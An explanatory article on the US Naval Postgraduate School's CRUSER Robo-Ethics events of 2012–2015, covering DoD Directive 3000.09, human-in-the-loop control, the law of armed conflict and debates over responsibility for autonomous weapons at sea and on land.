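# CRUSER's Robo-Ethics workshops on autonomous weapons and military robotics

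## CRUSER and the questions its ethics events took up

The Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER) is a programme of the US Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California. It supports work on unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles, both remotely controlled and autonomous. Between January 2012 and April 2015, CRUSER ran four events on the ethics of these machines, called the Robo-Ethics series. Participants across the series included officers, engineers, lawyers and philosophers, who discussed how far armed forces may trust a machine with lethal force.

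The Naval Postgraduate School is a graduate university that the Navy runs mainly for serving officers. Its students come from all the US services and from abroad, and many have operational experience. Its faculty also do research for paying sponsors. By its own figures, the school spent more than $132.5 million on sponsored programmes in fiscal 2014, about three quarters of it on research.

CRUSER began with the Secretary of the Navy's *CRUSER Letter of Marque* (2011), a memorandum dated 1 February. (A letter of marque was once a government's licence for a private captain to attack enemy ships.) The memorandum authorised the Naval Postgraduate School to set up a consortium that would "shape generations of naval officers" through education, research and experiments with robotics at sea, and let people across the Defense Department exchange results. The Office of Naval Research, the Navy's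 science-funding arm, was to pay for it. Robert Work, then Under Secretary of the Navy, gave the school the task, and CRUSER officially launched on 31 March at a research fair at the school.

CRUSER's funding was small at first. Englehorn (2012), in *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)*, the programme's annual report for fiscal 2012, listed $200,000 for fiscal 2011 and $1.4 million for 2012, with $3 million expected in 2013 and $5 million in each of the three years after that. Membership rose faster. The Naval Postgraduate School put the initial number at seven, and Englehorn counted 375 members at the start of fiscal 2012 and just over 800 at its end. Buettner (2015), then CRUSER's director, reported in the briefing *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research* that it had 2,464 members by August 2015. The largest group, 947,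 came from industry. Anyone with an interest could join, and members got a newsletter and invitations to events, so the figures are a better measure of how widely CRUSER's news spread than of how many people worked on its projects.

Most of that work was engineering. In its first years CRUSER backed an underwater sensor network, a contest between swarms of small aircraft, and a scheme for passing messages between ships with printed square codes and cameras. Its motto nonetheless began "From Technical to Ethical". Ethics had practical importance because the school's graduates would go on to command or buy these machines. Englehorn said CRUSER meant to study legal constraints and the trade-off between a machine's autonomy and the risk to a mission, alongside sensors and controls. In *CRUSER Brings Together Robotics and Unmanned Systems at NPS*, the Naval Postgraduate School described one department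 working on how a robot finds its way across a battlefield while another worked on the ethics of sending it there. CRUSER was to put the two in touch. One of the first projects it funded was on programming the law of armed conflict, the international rules on conduct in war, into unmanned systems.

Ethics therefore entered CRUSER's work as part of officers' education. CRUSER was not set up as an outside check on the Navy's robotics. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Robo-Ethics* (2012), the programme for the first event, presented the symposium simply as one activity towards the goals that Work had set.

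### Earlier work with Navy backing

The Office of Naval Research had already paid for a study of the subject, *Autonomous Military Robotics*, by Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) of California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo. They noted with some surprise that the Pentagon's 2007–2032 roadmap for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics". Congress, meanwhile, wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015.

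Lin and colleagues defined a robot as a powered machine that senses, thinks and acts. They called a robot autonomous if, once switched on, it could operate in the real world for extended periods without outside control, at least in some respects. They chose this modest definition to keep free will and personhood out of the argument. They argued that armed robots could save soldiers' lives and might commit fewer war crimes, because a robot does not tire, panic or avenge a dead friend. Robots might also deter other people's crimes by recording them. Lin and colleagues weighed these benefits against the risks that a robot would malfunction, that an enemy would capture or hack it, and that leaders would go to war more readily with fewer of their own troops at stake. They also asked who would be responsible for an unlawful killing.

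Lin and colleagues took their standard of success from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who held that a robot need not be ethically perfect but must do better than human soldiers, above all in obeying the law. They thought this a low bar, given how often soldiers break the law, but conceded that programming a machine to obey it might be harder than it first appears. Showing that a robot meets the standard requires measuring how often it errs in conditions like those the soldiers faced, and in 2008 there was no such robot to measure. Even a lower error rate would not settle who is responsible for the errors that remain.

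Arkin made the same argument in Monterey in a CRUSER-sponsored lecture in August 2011, five months before the first Robo-Ethics event, according to the lecture's poster (Arkin, 2011, *2011_08 CRUSER Lecture*). "Lethal autonomy is already here," Arkin told the audience, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Behavior in Lethal Autonomous Systems Expert Lectures at NPS*. Arkin acknowledged that such systems would sometimes fail, but would consider them a success if they failed less often than people.

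A three-day workshop in Monterey, "Ethics and Warfighting Technologies", is harder to date. The Naval Postgraduate School's account gives the days, 2 to 4 August, but no year. It names Jeffrey Kline as director of CRUSER, which rules out any year before 2011. The school archived what appears to be the same story, *University Faculty Keynote Workshop on Ethics in Emerging Defense Technologies* (2013), in April 2013, which leaves 2011 or 2012. A Duck of Minerva blog post of 8 August 2012, *Field Reports* (2012), makes 2012 more likely, since its author had spent the previous week with people from the same network of ethics centres that met in Monterey. If so, the workshop took place half a year after the first Robo-Ethics event and cannot have helped prepare for it.

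George Lucas, a professor of ethics at the school, organised the workshop. He and Arkin had both advised on the 2008 study. The keynote was about cyber war, particularly the difficulty of retaliating in proportion when nobody can be sure who attacked. Kline said that faculty who knew the field advised students and colleagues when ethical questions came up in the robotics research. Lucas wanted the discussion to cover what armed forces "should do, and must do" as well as what they should not do.

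### The four events and their name

Buettner's briefing of August 2015 has the clearest list of the series. The table adds exact days and titles from CRUSER's other records.

| Date | Title or subject | Place | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 January 2012 | "Robo-Ethics: Rhetoric vs. Reality" | Pentagon Conference Center | Four panels, for Defense Department employees only |
| September 2013 | Ethics of unmanned systems in a more widely spread fleet | Monterey, with a live stream | Two-hour panel debate |
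| March 2014 | "The Naval Commander's Perspective" | San Diego, with video links to four other sites | Three-hour panel on a fictional crisis in the South China Sea |
| 14–16 April 2015 | "Exploring the Operational Limits of Military Robots" | Monterey and San Diego | Exercise for teams of junior officers |

After the Pentagon symposium, CRUSER planned a second one for San Diego in May 2013. Buettner's list includes no event that month, and the San Diego event took place in March 2014.

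The series is officially called the CRUSER Robo-Ethics Continuing Education Series, or RECES. The name seems to date from 2013. CRUSER called the Pentagon event an "education symposium" in the announcement published as sUAS News' *CRUSER* (2011), and the longer name appears on the Naval Postgraduate School's web page for September 2013, *CRUSER Sponsored Robo-Ethics Continuing Education Series (archived)* (2013). CRUSER used "Continuum" for other programmes. At the Technical Continuum each spring, engineers presented work on ideas from an earlier workshop, and the Navy Robotics Education Continuum was an effort to align courses at the Navy's three main schools. Calling the ethics series the "Robo-Ethics Continuum" would confuse it with these programmes.

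CRUSER's own count is also inconsistent. Englehorn (2015), in *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER) FY15 Annual*, called the April 2015 exercise the "third event" in the series and, a few lines later, the "fourth activity in the full" series. Four matches Buettner's list. Counting from September 2013, when the series had its name, would give three, which may explain the slip.

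### The basic terms, on the deck of a ship

A ship's defensive gun can illustrate the vocabulary of these events. A destroyer's radar-guided gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, shoots down missiles in the last few kilometres of their flight. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds, so the crew has only ten seconds to respond.

If the gun's computer picks out a radar track but an operator must press a key before the gun fires, the operator is *in the loop*, because a person approves each engagement. If the captain switches the gun to automatic, the computer picks the track and opens fire while the operator watches a screen and can order it to stop. That operator is *on the loop*. The switch lets the gun fire seconds sooner, which may save the ship. It also reduces human control, because a supervisor who needs five seconds to see that something is wrong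 has only five left to act, and the gun may already have fired by then.

In automatic mode the gun is an *autonomous weapon* under the Defense Department's definition, reprinted in DefenceTalk's *Pentagon* (2012), even with a supervisor in the room. Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The breadth of this definition helps to explain a disagreement about whether such weapons already existed. Arkin held in 2011 that lethal autonomy existed and that armed forces were using it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described "fully autonomous weapons" as machines that did not yet exist. Whether a reader agrees with Arkin depends on whether they count a supervised ship's gun or only a machine that hunts for targets with nobody watching.

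Two duties in the law of armed conflict apply to the gun's use. The first, *distinction*, is the duty to attack only military targets. Far out at sea, a small object coming in low and fast is almost certainly a missile, and a computer can distinguish it from the background well enough. In a busy strait, the same radar may also show an airliner or a friendly helicopter, and a mistake can kill people who are not lawful targets.

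*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and shells that miss may hit a fishing fleet. Protecting a destroyer and its crew is a large military advantage, but it is a different kind of thing from civilian harm, and radar data can't settle how to weigh the two. The gun fires so fast that a person can make this judgement only beforehand, when deciding whether to allow automatic fire in those waters that day.

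If the gun then shoots down an airliner, who is to blame? The captain switched it on but did not choose the target, and the programmers wrote the targeting rules without knowing anything about the strait. Lin and colleagues listed candidates from the manufacturer to the field commander, and even the machine itself. The fear that none of them could fairly be blamed is called the *responsibility gap*. The gap is relatively narrow for a ship's gun, which defends one place for a short time on a captain's order. It would be wider for a machine that patrolled for weeks and attacked people on land.

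### Directive 3000.09 as issued in 2012

When the Pentagon panels met in January 2012, the Defense Department had no public policy on autonomy in weapons. It issued one, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November that year. Two days earlier, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had published a report on fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch called the directive the first policy announcement by any country on such weapons.

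The main rule in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected.) The rule does not require a human in the loop, and the policy sets no standard for what is "appropriate". Judgement exercised in advance, like the captain's decision to allow automatic fire, can evidently count.

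Much of the rest concerns sound engineering. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and look for unforeseen behaviour. After any change, they must check that the safety features still work. A weapon must complete its engagement within the time its commander intended, or else break off or request further human input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. Whoever authorises or operates the weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war.

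The department then sorted weapons by use. Three kinds could go through the ordinary process for buying weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons, provided that those on unmanned craft do not start choosing new targets when they lose contact with their operators;
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks, and that do not select people as targets;
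- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment.

Anything else needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive the conditions for that approval, except the legal review. The directive did not cover cyber weapons or mines.

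The destroyer's gun falls under the second item, so the Navy could keep it on automatic without approval at that level. The same gun would not be exempt if it chose its own targets from a boat with no crew, because the exemption covers only platforms with people aboard. This part of the policy mattered most to CRUSER, whose whole subject was uncrewed craft.

Paul Bello, who ran an artificial intelligence programme at the Office of Naval Research, drew a stronger message from the directive and the Pentagon's roadmap. In *Moral Machines in the Military Sphere*, he told an audience that there was no foreseeable plan to remove humans from the loop where lethal force was concerned. That may well have been an accurate account of the department's intentions, but the directive itself was less restrictive. It allowed some defensive weapons to fire under supervision alone and set out a procedure under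 which senior officials could approve the others. The Department of Defense kept the words about appropriate levels of human judgment when it revised the policy in January 2023.

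## The 2012 Pentagon symposium and the 2013 debate in Monterey

CRUSER held its first Robo-Ethics event for people who worked on military policy and operations in and around Washington. The Office of Naval Research and the Navy staff's information dominance office co-sponsored it with CRUSER. The event had four independent two-hour panels, and according to the announcement in sUAS News, Defense Department employees could attend one or all of them.

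Englehorn's annual report for 2012 put attendance at more than 100 over the two days. Englehorn's list of organisations includes the State Department and Virginia Tech, so the organisers seem not to have applied the rule about Defense Department employees very strictly. The panellists came from the Navy's three schools, the Secretary of Defense's staff and the Navy's legal corps, and one was a retired general. Their fields included weapons engineering, operations research, naval history, international law and applied ethics. Most of the naval officers among them had held a command. Englehorn did not name the panellists, and the catalogue entry for the Naval Postgraduate School's *Panelist Biographies, Robo-ethics* (2012) lists no names.

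### The four panels

The first panel was titled "Robot Rhetoric: Revolution or Evolution?" The answer matters because the Navy can probably manage with existing law and training if unmanned systems are one more step after the torpedo and the guided missile, but may need new laws and training if they are a revolution.

The second panel dealt with the law of armed conflict. Two years later, lawyers were still at an early stage in applying it to autonomous weapons. That year the Naval War College held its own workshop for about four dozen people from five countries' armed forces, the Red Cross and universities. Amann (2014), in *Naval War College workshop mulls law, autonomous weapons/robot warriors*, listed the questions raised there, including how well a weapon could tell who is a combatant and how far humans must control the decision to kill.

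The third panel, "Reciprocity: Worth Killing For vs. Worth Dying For", was about risk. In the knightly tradition, a fighter who tries to kill accepts that he may die, but a drone operator on another continent faces almost no such risk. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Panel Three* (2012) used a phrase from the columnist George Will, who had asked what it means when something worth killing for is not worth dying for. The panel was to discuss whether a gross imbalance in capability might change how the two sides treat the rules on conduct in war, and what that would mean for policy.

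If the weaker side's fighters cannot reach the drone's operators, they may be tempted to attack civilians instead, or to hide among civilians so that the drone cannot lawfully strike. The law of armed conflict excuses neither, because a side's duties do not depend on its enemy's equipment. But a planner who expects such a response should count it as a drawback of using drones. The problem has little to do with autonomy, since it arises just as much when a person is at the controls. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, noted that critics have struggled to explain why death by an autonomous weapon is morally different from death at a human's hands. They asked whether the usual objections differ from objections to any long-distance weapon, and the objection about reciprocity does not.

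The fourth panel, on praise and blame, came closer to what is special about autonomous machines. The abstract in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Panel Four* (2012) notes that the services recognise people who perform well, and that those who perform badly may suffer for it. But when equipment such as a radar fails, nobody ordinarily blames the user unless the user was negligent. Engineers study the failure and build more redundancy into the next version. The abstract suggests that semi-autonomous and fully autonomous robots are "a different order of technology", and that responsibility becomes more ambiguous as autonomy increases. The panel asked how best to assign accountability, and how a machine's technical capabilities affect the choices and responsibilities of those in command.

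The contrast with radar is useful, although the abstract doesn't explain it. A faulty radar may show an airliner as a warplane, but an officer still decides whether to fire, and investigators can ask whether that officer should have checked other evidence first. If an autonomous weapon makes the same mistake, it attacks the airliner, and there may be no human decision about that aircraft to investigate.

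Englehorn recorded three concerns among the participants. They wanted to know how the issues should affect the policy on fully autonomous systems that the Pentagon was then drafting. They thought money was a significant driver. They also saw a difficulty in making autonomous weapons an option that tactical commanders are willing to use. A commander who does not trust a weapon may leave it unused even if policy permits it.

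The organisers ran a short online survey afterwards. According to Englehorn, the "overwhelming majority" of those who responded found the event professionally worthwhile and would come again. The report does not give the number of responses or the size of the majority, so this is evidence of little more than goodwill. Several respondents wanted contractors and outside academics in the audience, and at least one asked for panellists and examples less centred on the Navy. The organisers had kept the first audience narrow to encourage frank discussion, but agreed that a more open event could attract broad interest.

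### Goffi and Lucas on two meanings of autonomy

Three months after the symposium, CRUSER (2012) printed two short articles on machine morality in its April newsletter. Emmanuel Goffi, a French Air Force captain who taught ethics at his service's academy, wrote the first. George Lucas, the ethics professor who organised the Monterey workshop on warfighting technologies, wrote a response. They largely agreed, and both criticised how other people used the word "autonomy".

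Goffi wrote that autonomy, for an engineer, means independence from control, so a robot is more autonomous the less human oversight it needs. Moral autonomy is a different concept, which Goffi took from Immanuel Kant. For Kant, an autonomous will gives itself its own law. A machine that follows its programmers' rules does not do this, even if it runs unsupervised for a long time.

Goffi used the distinction against Ronald Arkin's claim that robots could be more ethical than soldiers because they have no feelings and follow rules rationally. Citing the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, Goffi argued that moral behaviour also involves learning what is good and acting with the intention of achieving it, so a robot designed without emotion could not have real moral autonomy. He did not conclude that armed robots were unacceptable. He expected their technical autonomy to keep growing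 and saw no reason to demand moral autonomy of them as well.

Lucas went further and criticised both camps. He thought that Arkin confused matters by speaking of an "ethical governor", his name for software meant to keep a robot's use of force within the rules. He also thought that critics such as Noel Sharkey, a University of Sheffield computer scientist who was campaigning for international regulation, worried needlessly about killer robots running amok. Lucas pointed out that a cruise missile and a Roomba vacuum cleaner are both autonomous in the technical sense, since both deal with obstacles without help. But the missile does not choose a new target on the way, and the Roomba does not consider whether to shoot a burglar. He wanted military robots to be similarly safe, reliable, and confined to "highly scripted mission environments" in which they obey the law of armed conflict. He considered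 legal compliance "a far simpler domain of behavior to engineer" than ethics.

That last step is the weakest. Some legal rules, such as a ban on firing inside a marked zone, are simple enough to program, but distinction and proportionality often are not. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report on fully autonomous weapons published two days before Directive 3000.09, used the example of a frightened civilian and a threatening enemy fighter. A soldier tells them apart by understanding what they intend, which Human Rights Watch thought a robot could not do. If that is right, a machine cannot comply with the law in a crowded street without some of the judgement that Lucas wanted to leave out. His argument is stronger for the open sea or an empty desert, where a tight script can rule out most hard cases in advance.

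Lucas also predicted that the Pentagon's policy would permit lethal force only from semi-autonomous systems with human oversight, limit fully autonomous ones to non-lethal weapons, and rule out machines that identify targets independently. The November 2012 directive was more permissive than he expected.

### Roff and Foust in Monterey

It is unclear whether CRUSER cancelled the repeat symposium planned for San Diego in May 2013 or postponed it until the March 2014 panel there. The Naval Postgraduate School's *CRUSER Sponsored Robo-Ethics Continuing Education Series* (2013), a web page archived from April 2013, does not settle this, because it advertises a research fair with activities for children despite its title. The next known event was a debate in Monterey on 24 September 2013, during a workshop where students generated ideas for naval warfare. Anyone could watch the live stream, so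 CRUSER had taken the advice to widen the audience.

The debate was about whether the ethical dangers of unmanned and autonomous weapons outweighed the ethical rewards. Joshua Foust, a freelance journalist who had written "A Liberal Case for Drones", argued that the rewards were greater. Heather Roff, a visiting associate professor at the University of Denver who had written on responsibility for killing by robots, argued that the dangers were greater. Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the Naval Postgraduate School who specialized in the ethics of remote killing, moderated. The three recordings in the school's *CRUSER Robo-Ethics Continuing Education Series (RECES)* (2013) suggest that Foust spoke first, then Roff, and then they debated directly. The fullest written account is a news story for the school by Stewart (2013), *NPS Challenges Students to Consider the Ethics of Unmanned Systems*.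 It is a selection of quotations, so some replies may be missing.

Foust argued that people are "deeply flawed moral actors in war". Unlike a machine, a soldier who has just seen a friend die may want revenge. Foust granted that emotion also includes compassion and mercy, but thought that removing the desire for revenge could make combat more precise and less harmful to civilians. He asked why a machine should not be built if it could decide as well as a person.

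Roff replied that Foust was looking only at soldiers' vices. Soldiers also show empathy and mercy, she said, and she did not think a machine could mimic human judgement. Human Rights Watch had similarly counted human feeling among the non-legal protections for civilians. The two debaters were partly answering different questions. Foust's case holds only if the machine's decisions are as good as a person's, and neither side had data on that. Roff's point about mercy would apply even to a machine that obeyed the law perfectly, because soldiers can decide to spare enemies whom the law often permits them to shoot, and nothing in the law would require a machine to do the same.

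Much of the debate was about whether an operator, commander or manufacturer could be liable if a weapon did something its users had not intended. "What would the machine be guilty of, algorithmic manslaughter?" Roff asked. She argued that violating a right means wronging someone intentionally. Like a toaster, a robot without full moral agency has no such intentions, so it can neither violate a right nor uphold one.

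Here Roff shared Goffi and Lucas's premise that machines are not moral agents, but she came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Lucas concluded that engineers should stop talking about ethics and build reliable tools, while Roff concluded that a machine should not be making these decisions at all. Her definition is open to question, though, because most people would say that a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian violated the pedestrian's rights, even though the driver intended no wrong.

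Foust answered that armed forces had an interest in making sure an autonomous weapon worked at least as well as a soldier, which would leave less need to worry about liability. Better weapons would mean fewer wrongful deaths, but each victim's family would still want to know who was responsible, and Foust's answer does not address that.

Roff said that a human chain of command can answer for what it does, while a lethal autonomous robot breaks the chain because "the machine itself becomes the commander". In Stewart's account, Foust did not address this directly. Lucas's newsletter article contains a possible reply, which is that a machine on a scripted mission does not command anything because officers have set its targets and limits. Whether Roff is right therefore depends on how much the officers leave the machine to decide. An officer who orders it to destroy the radar station on a given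 hill has chosen the target, but one who orders it to find and attack enemy forces anywhere in a province leaves much of that choice to the machine.

Foust thought that no commander would want an unpredictable weapon that performs badly, and that armed forces, as rational actors, would not pay to develop one. Roff doubted that governments would take the time to get such a weapon right. Her main example was the original M16 rifle, which the US Army rushed to troops in Vietnam in the 1960s and which jammed in combat. The example shows that a rational army can field a bad weapon when it is in a hurry. Soldiers died before the Army fixed the rifle, and early faults in an autonomous weapon could also harm civilians. The 2012 directive's waiver for urgent military need allowed for the kind of haste that worried Roff.

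Foust argued that the debate had come too late. He said that counter-mortar systems in Afghanistan already detected incoming mortar fire, located its source, and killed the people there faster than a human could react. He thought people accepted this only because the systems were defensive.

Foust described the example inaccurately. C-RAM, the American gun that protected bases from mortars, is a land version of the Phalanx ship's gun. It shoots at the shell in the air, not at the people who launched it. Separate radars can trace a shell back to its launch point, but soldiers decide whether to fire there. Foust seems to have conflated the two systems. The directive's exemption for supervised defences also would not have covered automatic return fire at a mortar crew, because it excludes people as targets. Foust was still right that armed forces already let machines respond to incoming fire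 faster than any person could, though this is less alarming than his example.

Roff replied that such systems are automated, not autonomous. On the usual understanding, an automated machine gives a fixed response to a known trigger, while an autonomous one must choose what to do in situations its designers did not specify. Roff objected to autonomous systems, which would have to turn the "context dependent and nuanced" parts of international law into ones and zeros. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, because machines differ by degrees, and the Pentagon's own definition does not use it. Three years later, Horowitz (2016) still wrote in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that lethal autonomous weapons did not generally exist, which was closer to Roff's usage than to Foust's.

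### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had raised Roff's question about liability years earlier. In 2004, Andreas Matthias wrote of a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn, because their makers cannot fully predict what they will do. In "Killer Robots", a 2007 paper in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow used this problem to argue against autonomous weapons. Sparrow later gave a talk on war at sea in the Robo-Ethics series, in 2015.

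Sparrow argued that people can fight a war justly only if someone can fairly be held to account for the deaths in it, which he regarded as part of the minimum respect we owe even to enemies. He also argued that no one can fairly be held to account for deaths caused by a sufficiently autonomous weapon. He concluded that using such a weapon is wrong, even if it makes few mistakes.

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the second premise, a commander sends an armed drone to find and destroy mobile rocket launchers in a desert. The drone learned to recognise launchers from thousands of images. It finds a truck with a raised drilling mast, classifies it as a launcher and fires, killing four people who were digging a well.

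*The programmers* might be to blame if they had been careless. But suppose they tested the drone thoroughly, found that about one attack in 200 hit the wrong kind of vehicle, and told the Navy so. Sparrow would argue that if a system really chooses for itself, its makers cannot control its choices, and it would be unfair to blame them for one they warned might happen.

The commander knew the error rate, had no reports of civilians in the area, and judged the launchers dangerous enough to justify the risk, but never saw the truck or chose to attack it. Sparrow thought that the more the weapon's own choices explain the result, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it.

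The drone selected the truck, but holding someone responsible partly means being able to punish them, and a drone cannot suffer punishment or regret what it did. The Navy can retrain it or scrap it, as engineers do with a faulty radar.

Sparrow compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to act unpredictably but do not understand enough to be fully responsible. The responsibility gap lies between simple tools, whose users are responsible, and full moral agents, who are responsible for themselves.

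The most common reply is that responsibility lies in the human decisions made before the attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, a legal response to Human Rights Watch, Schmitt (2013) argued that someone must still decide how to program a weapon, and that anyone who programs it to commit war crimes is accountable, as are superiors who knew or should have known. This argument deals well with malice and negligence, but the desert example involves neither.

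The commander's knowledge of the risk may still matter. With an error rate of one in 200 and independent attacks, the chance of at least one wrong strike in 200 attacks is about 63%. Whoever approves a campaign of that size knows that a mistake is more likely than not, though not when or where it will happen. It seems fair to ask that person to justify the whole policy, including the expected deaths. This means that someone has to answer for the deaths of the four well-diggers, though it does not make the commander guilty of killing them in the way that a murderer would be.

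Another reply is that some deaths in war are already nobody's fault. A guided missile with a broken fin may hit a house even though everyone involved took proper care. People call this a tragic accident, and few conclude that guided missiles are wrong in themselves. If Goffi and Lucas are right that a machine makes no moral decisions, the drone's error is the same kind of accident. Sparrow's argument depends on the two cases being different, which they are only when a weapon is independent enough that its behaviour is more than a malfunction. His argument is therefore strong against machines that choose their own objectives but weak against the scripted ones Lucas had in mind.

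States can also pay compensation without anyone being personally at fault, since international law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do. The well-diggers' families could then claim against the state. But compensation does not provide the individual blame that Sparrow requires in his first premise, so this reply works only for those who think he requires too much.

Arkin and Foust would challenge the premise more directly, arguing that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, insisting on someone to blame could lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers would have killed ten civilians in the same campaign in which a drone killed four. Using soldiers would give investigators people to question, but six more civilians would die. In a later paper, *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow conceded that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains was stronger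 than critics had usually acknowledged, though he still thought there was something ethically wrong with such targeting.

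## The scenario exercises of 2014 and 2015 and the question of a ban

After the Monterey debate, CRUSER gave speakers a crisis to respond to instead of asking whether autonomous weapons were acceptable in general. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Robo Ethics 2014* (2014), a description posted with a video of the San Diego panel, sets the scenario in the South China Sea in the year "20YY", amid regional unrest. Robert Work, who had since left the Navy Department for a think tank, had used the same shorthand for an unspecified future year in the title of a January 2014 report on robotic warfare. Six panellists were to advise on the scenario's ethical dilemmas. Two represented the machines' users, one as a future commander and one as an operator. The others were a lawyer, an ethicist, a roboticist and someone from industry.

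The description doesn't name the panellists or describe the dilemmas. It says that the decisions concerned the use of people, remotely operated machines and robots. An invented case can show why that choice is difficult. Suppose twenty fishing boats approach a disputed reef, and the commander suspects that some carry armed militia. Sailors in a patrol boat can hail the fishermen and judge their reactions, but they risk being shot at. A remotely operated boat keeps the sailors safe but depends on a radio link that an opponent can jam. An autonomous boat can carry on through the jamming, but only if someone has decided in advance what it may do when a fishing boat comes within 200 metres. The lawyer would want to know whether the people aboard the fishing boats are lawful targets, and the roboticist would ask whether the autonomous boat's cameras can distinguish a rifle from a boathook.

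### Sparrow and Lucas on war at sea

In March 2015, Robert Sparrow gave a talk to a CRUSER colloquium, "When Robots Rule the Waves", on the special problems of autonomous weapons at sea. According to the abstract in *CRUSER Colloquium* (2015), writers on the ethics of autonomous weapons had concentrated on aircraft and neglected boats and submarines. Sparrow was an opponent of autonomous weapons and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of them.

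The published version had a second author, George Lucas, who disagreed with Sparrow in the wider dispute. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, Sparrow and Lucas (2016) deliberately left that dispute open and kept to questions about the sea. The abstract of the talk had said that several of these questions "stand as significant barriers" to using such craft ethically in some roles, while the joint paper said only that they "may" do so.

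Sparrow and Lucas began with how naval war differs from war on land. Anyone who goes to sea may end up in the water, so sailors have a duty to rescue the shipwrecked, including enemies, when they can do so without serious danger to themselves. An attacker can rarely target one person on a ship without endangering everyone aboard, so the law deals mainly with vessels. Warships are easier to tell from civilian craft than fighters are from civilians in a town, but warships share the water with merchant ships because trade continues in wartime and nobody owns the high seas.

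The law that applies to an armed robot submarine depends on whether it is a vessel or a weapon. Most of the lawyers whom Sparrow and Lucas consulted regarded large autonomous craft as vessels. A vessel must keep a proper lookout and must not fire on ships that have surrendered, and it may have to help survivors. If the submarine is a weapon, these duties fall on the officer who launches it, who must make sure that its use is lawful. Classing it as a weapon sounds more convenient for a navy, but a weapon that roams the ocean by itself is much like a drifting mine, which international law forbids unless it disarms itself within an hour.

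The rules also differ within a country's territorial sea, where foreign ships have only a right of innocent passage, meaning they may pass through without threatening the coastal state. One naval lawyer cited in the paper thought that a robot submarine would have to surface and show lights to use this right. Sparrow and Lucas added that coastal states have reason to be suspicious of uncrewed craft, because a government risks no sailors by sending one and so may send it where it would not send a crew.

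On the high seas, any vessel may sail as long as it leaves others free to do the same. Sparrow and Lucas saw no reason to exclude a robot that avoided collisions as well as a human lookout would. But if the robot were armed, merchant captains might avoid the area, even if it almost never attacked the wrong ship. That would limit freedom of navigation in practice, even if the captains' fear were out of proportion to the danger.

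There is some evidence against this worry. Since 1979 the US Navy has had CAPTOR, a moored device that listens for enemy submarines and launches a torpedo without human approval. It has caused no significant international outcry. Sparrow and Lucas were cautious about this precedent, because CAPTOR stays in one place, threatens only submarines and had killed no civilians. They still thought governments would most likely accept armed robots at sea, as they had once accepted submarines.

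Distinction should be easiest for a machine that hunts submarines, because there are few civilian submarines and they mostly work around oil rigs and undersea cables. Sparrow and Lucas thought a machine operating on the surface would have trouble with neutral warships, merchant ships that might be carrying troops, and enemy ships that had surrendered or were too damaged to fight.

Proportionality can also be hard to judge at sea, even with fewer civilians nearby. Sparrow and Lucas argued that the ethical version of the rule, unlike the usual legal one, counts the deaths of enemy sailors as well. Combatants must also weigh damage to the environment, and currents can carry wreckage a long way. In 2016, Sparrow expected machines to remain unable to make such judgements for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thought they might eventually make them better than people do.

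### A frigate that has surrendered

Surrender shows why it matters whether a robot submarine is treated as a vessel or a weapon. Suppose an officer sends one out on Monday to sink enemy frigates in a stretch of open ocean. On Thursday it detects a frigate by the sound of its machinery. The frigate surrendered to an aircraft an hour earlier and is now drifting under a white flag.

Firing on a ship that has clearly surrendered is a war crime. But suppose instead that a crewed submarine had fired a torpedo from ten kilometres away, and the frigate had surrendered during the eight minutes or so that the torpedo, travelling at 40 knots, took to arrive. Sparrow and Lucas would call the sinking a tragedy but not a crime, because the frigate was a lawful target when the captain fired. If the robot submarine is a weapon, it is in effect a very slow torpedo, and the officer who launched it in good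 faith on Monday did nothing wrong. But if it is a vessel, it must be able to recognise the surrender.

That would be difficult under water, where the submarine relies mainly on sound and could not detect a white flag. It could surface to look, or ask a person ashore, but either might give away its position. The law requires all feasible precautions before an attack. The captain of a crewed submarine can reasonably argue that surfacing beside an enemy warship is not feasible because it would endanger the crew. A robot submarine has no crew, so Sparrow and Lucas thought the law might require more of it, perhaps even that it wait for human authorisation. They added that a navy would probably answer that losing the submarine could endanger friendly forces that depend on it.

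They considered two technical remedies. Warships might one day carry a beacon that signals surrender to machines, but until then a robot would have to recognise surrender from flags, lights and a ship's behaviour. Designers could also restrict the submarine to attacking ships that are firing, but this would make it much less useful because it could no longer ambush anyone.

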